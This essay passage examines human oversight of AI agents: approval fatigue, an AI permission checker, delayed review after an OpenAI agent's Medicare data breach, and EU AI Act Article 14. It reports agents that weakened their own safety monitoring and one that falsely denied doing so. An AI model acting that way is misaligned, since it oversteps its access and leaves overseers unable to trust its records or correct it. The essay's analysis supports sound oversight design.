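Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users reviewed the requests, because a user who rejected exactly the worst 7% would have the same rate as one who rejected 7% at random. But few people read the hundredth request of the day as carefully as the first, and Anthropic took the figure as a sign of approval fatigue.

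Another Anthropic study that year, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, tracked how users' habits change with experience. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

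These users no longer approve each step, but watch and step in when something looks wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, they have changed from a gate into a switch. This might be better oversight than clicking "approve" hundreds of times, particularly for someone who knows what the agent ought to be doing. However, it works only while the user is watching, and only for actions that are slow enough to stop or can be reversed. Individual users also may not have changed their habits, since those who were always comfortable with automation may have been more likely to reach their 750th session.

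Utah widens an AI's authority through a set number of cases, a reviewer and a later decision, whereas these users change a setting because they are tired of clicking and have had no disasters so far. Thirty sessions without trouble are compatible with serious problems in almost one session in ten, even though they feel like a strong record.

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by using a second AI to decide which of an agent's actions can go ahead. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. In the company's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It caught 83% of actions from a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, far more than the 30% assumed for the medic. But harmful actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 goes too far, only about 17% of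 this checker's objections would be correct, and a user who learns that most alarms are false may start to dismiss them.

The checker also has no access to facts that aren't recorded on the computer. A user may remember that the folder called "old" contains the only copy of the wedding photographs. As with the medic, the user's most valuable objections probably concern plain facts like this. Wording the request as "Is there another copy of these files?" instead of "Allow this command?" could bring them out.

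### Two incidents in which review came late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The loss model measures response time from when somebody sends the case, but here the government's wait began with the breach, and it had no case to review for at least two months. An agent taking one action a second could take more than five million actions in that time. Nothing suggests that this agent kept acting, but an arrangement that depends on review after the fact can't assume that an agent will stop while the reviewer is still unaware of the breach.

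Late review is also poorly suited to protecting privacy, because a hospital can replace a wrong tablet but can't undo the disclosure of a medical record. The effects may therefore have been minor more because of what the agent happened to reach than because of anything the reviewers did. Protection against disclosure has to come beforehand, from limits on which systems the agent can enter. Late review can prevent the next breach, but a delay of months postpones that protection too.

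The breach raises the question of who counts as the reviewer. OpenAI could judge what its agent had done, but the government was responsible for the people whose data was at risk. A company may decide in good faith that an incident was minor when the people affected would have wanted to know at once. A rule that requires notice within a fixed time, however severe the company thinks the incident is, takes that decision away from the party with the most reason to play it down. Utah has such a rule for the pilot programs in which an AI may diagnose patients and start treatment. Companies must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops working on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing everything it does.

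Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 20 October the company described two more recent ones, which ABC News covered. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

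A surgeon who reviews the log the next morning needs it to be complete. If the AI can switch off part of the log, the surgeon may be unable to tell a disastrous night from a quiet one. An agent that weakens its monitoring out of eagerness damages the record as much as one that is hiding something.

The false denial shows that asking an agent what it did is not enough. The wind-farm paramedics who slanted their accounts at least knew that a colleague might contradict them. An AI's account of what it did should count for little unless it matches a record the AI couldn't have altered.

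These agents interpreted ordinary instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, though no one had told them to, much as the AI on the ship might stretch its permission to treat appendicitis. Better wording might help, but it would be safer to make the agent unable to alter the monitoring, however it interprets its instructions. Any gap in monitoring should also trigger an alarm. On the ship, if the log stops for ten minutes, the medic could take over the drip without first working out why.

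OpenAI did find these cases, so late review has some use even against an agent that interferes with it. But the published cases can't show how many others went unnoticed, and the cases where interference worked best are the least likely to have been found.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to do five things:

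- understand the system's relevant abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, it requires each identification to be held for review, and nobody may act on it until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

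These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The ship's diagnostic AI would probably fall in the second group. The same amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act where, as LexBlog explains, sector-specific laws take precedence, so the rules for machines will mainly govern a factory robot's stop button.

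On a lenient reading, the medic could meet most of the requirements listed in Article 14. It doesn't require the overseer to know as much as the AI or to follow each step of its reasoning. The medic could learn that the system is unreliable with noisy ultrasound images, notice that today's image is noisy, and refuse to act on the diagnosis. The medic can also stop the drip.

The hardest part is interpreting the output correctly. The medic can read "appendicitis, 85%" and know that there is a 15% chance of something else. But it takes medical training to know what else it might be and whether the antibiotic would make it worse. Without that training, the medic can override the system but has little basis for deciding when to, and Article 26's competence requirement would be difficult to meet with a short course and a stop button.

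The Act refers to overseers in the plural, so a shipping company might argue that the medic and the surgeon satisfy it together, since the medic has the power to intervene and the surgeon has the competence. That argument seems good for a treatment that the surgeon can still correct in twelve hours. It is much weaker for a decision to leave helicopter range, because Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, and the ship would already have left range by the time the surgeon could judge the decision.

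No court has had to decide this, and much will depend on what regulators accept as proportionate. The provider can make the question easier by limiting the AI to a short list of treatments, so that the medic needs to understand only those, which a company could teach and an inspector could test.
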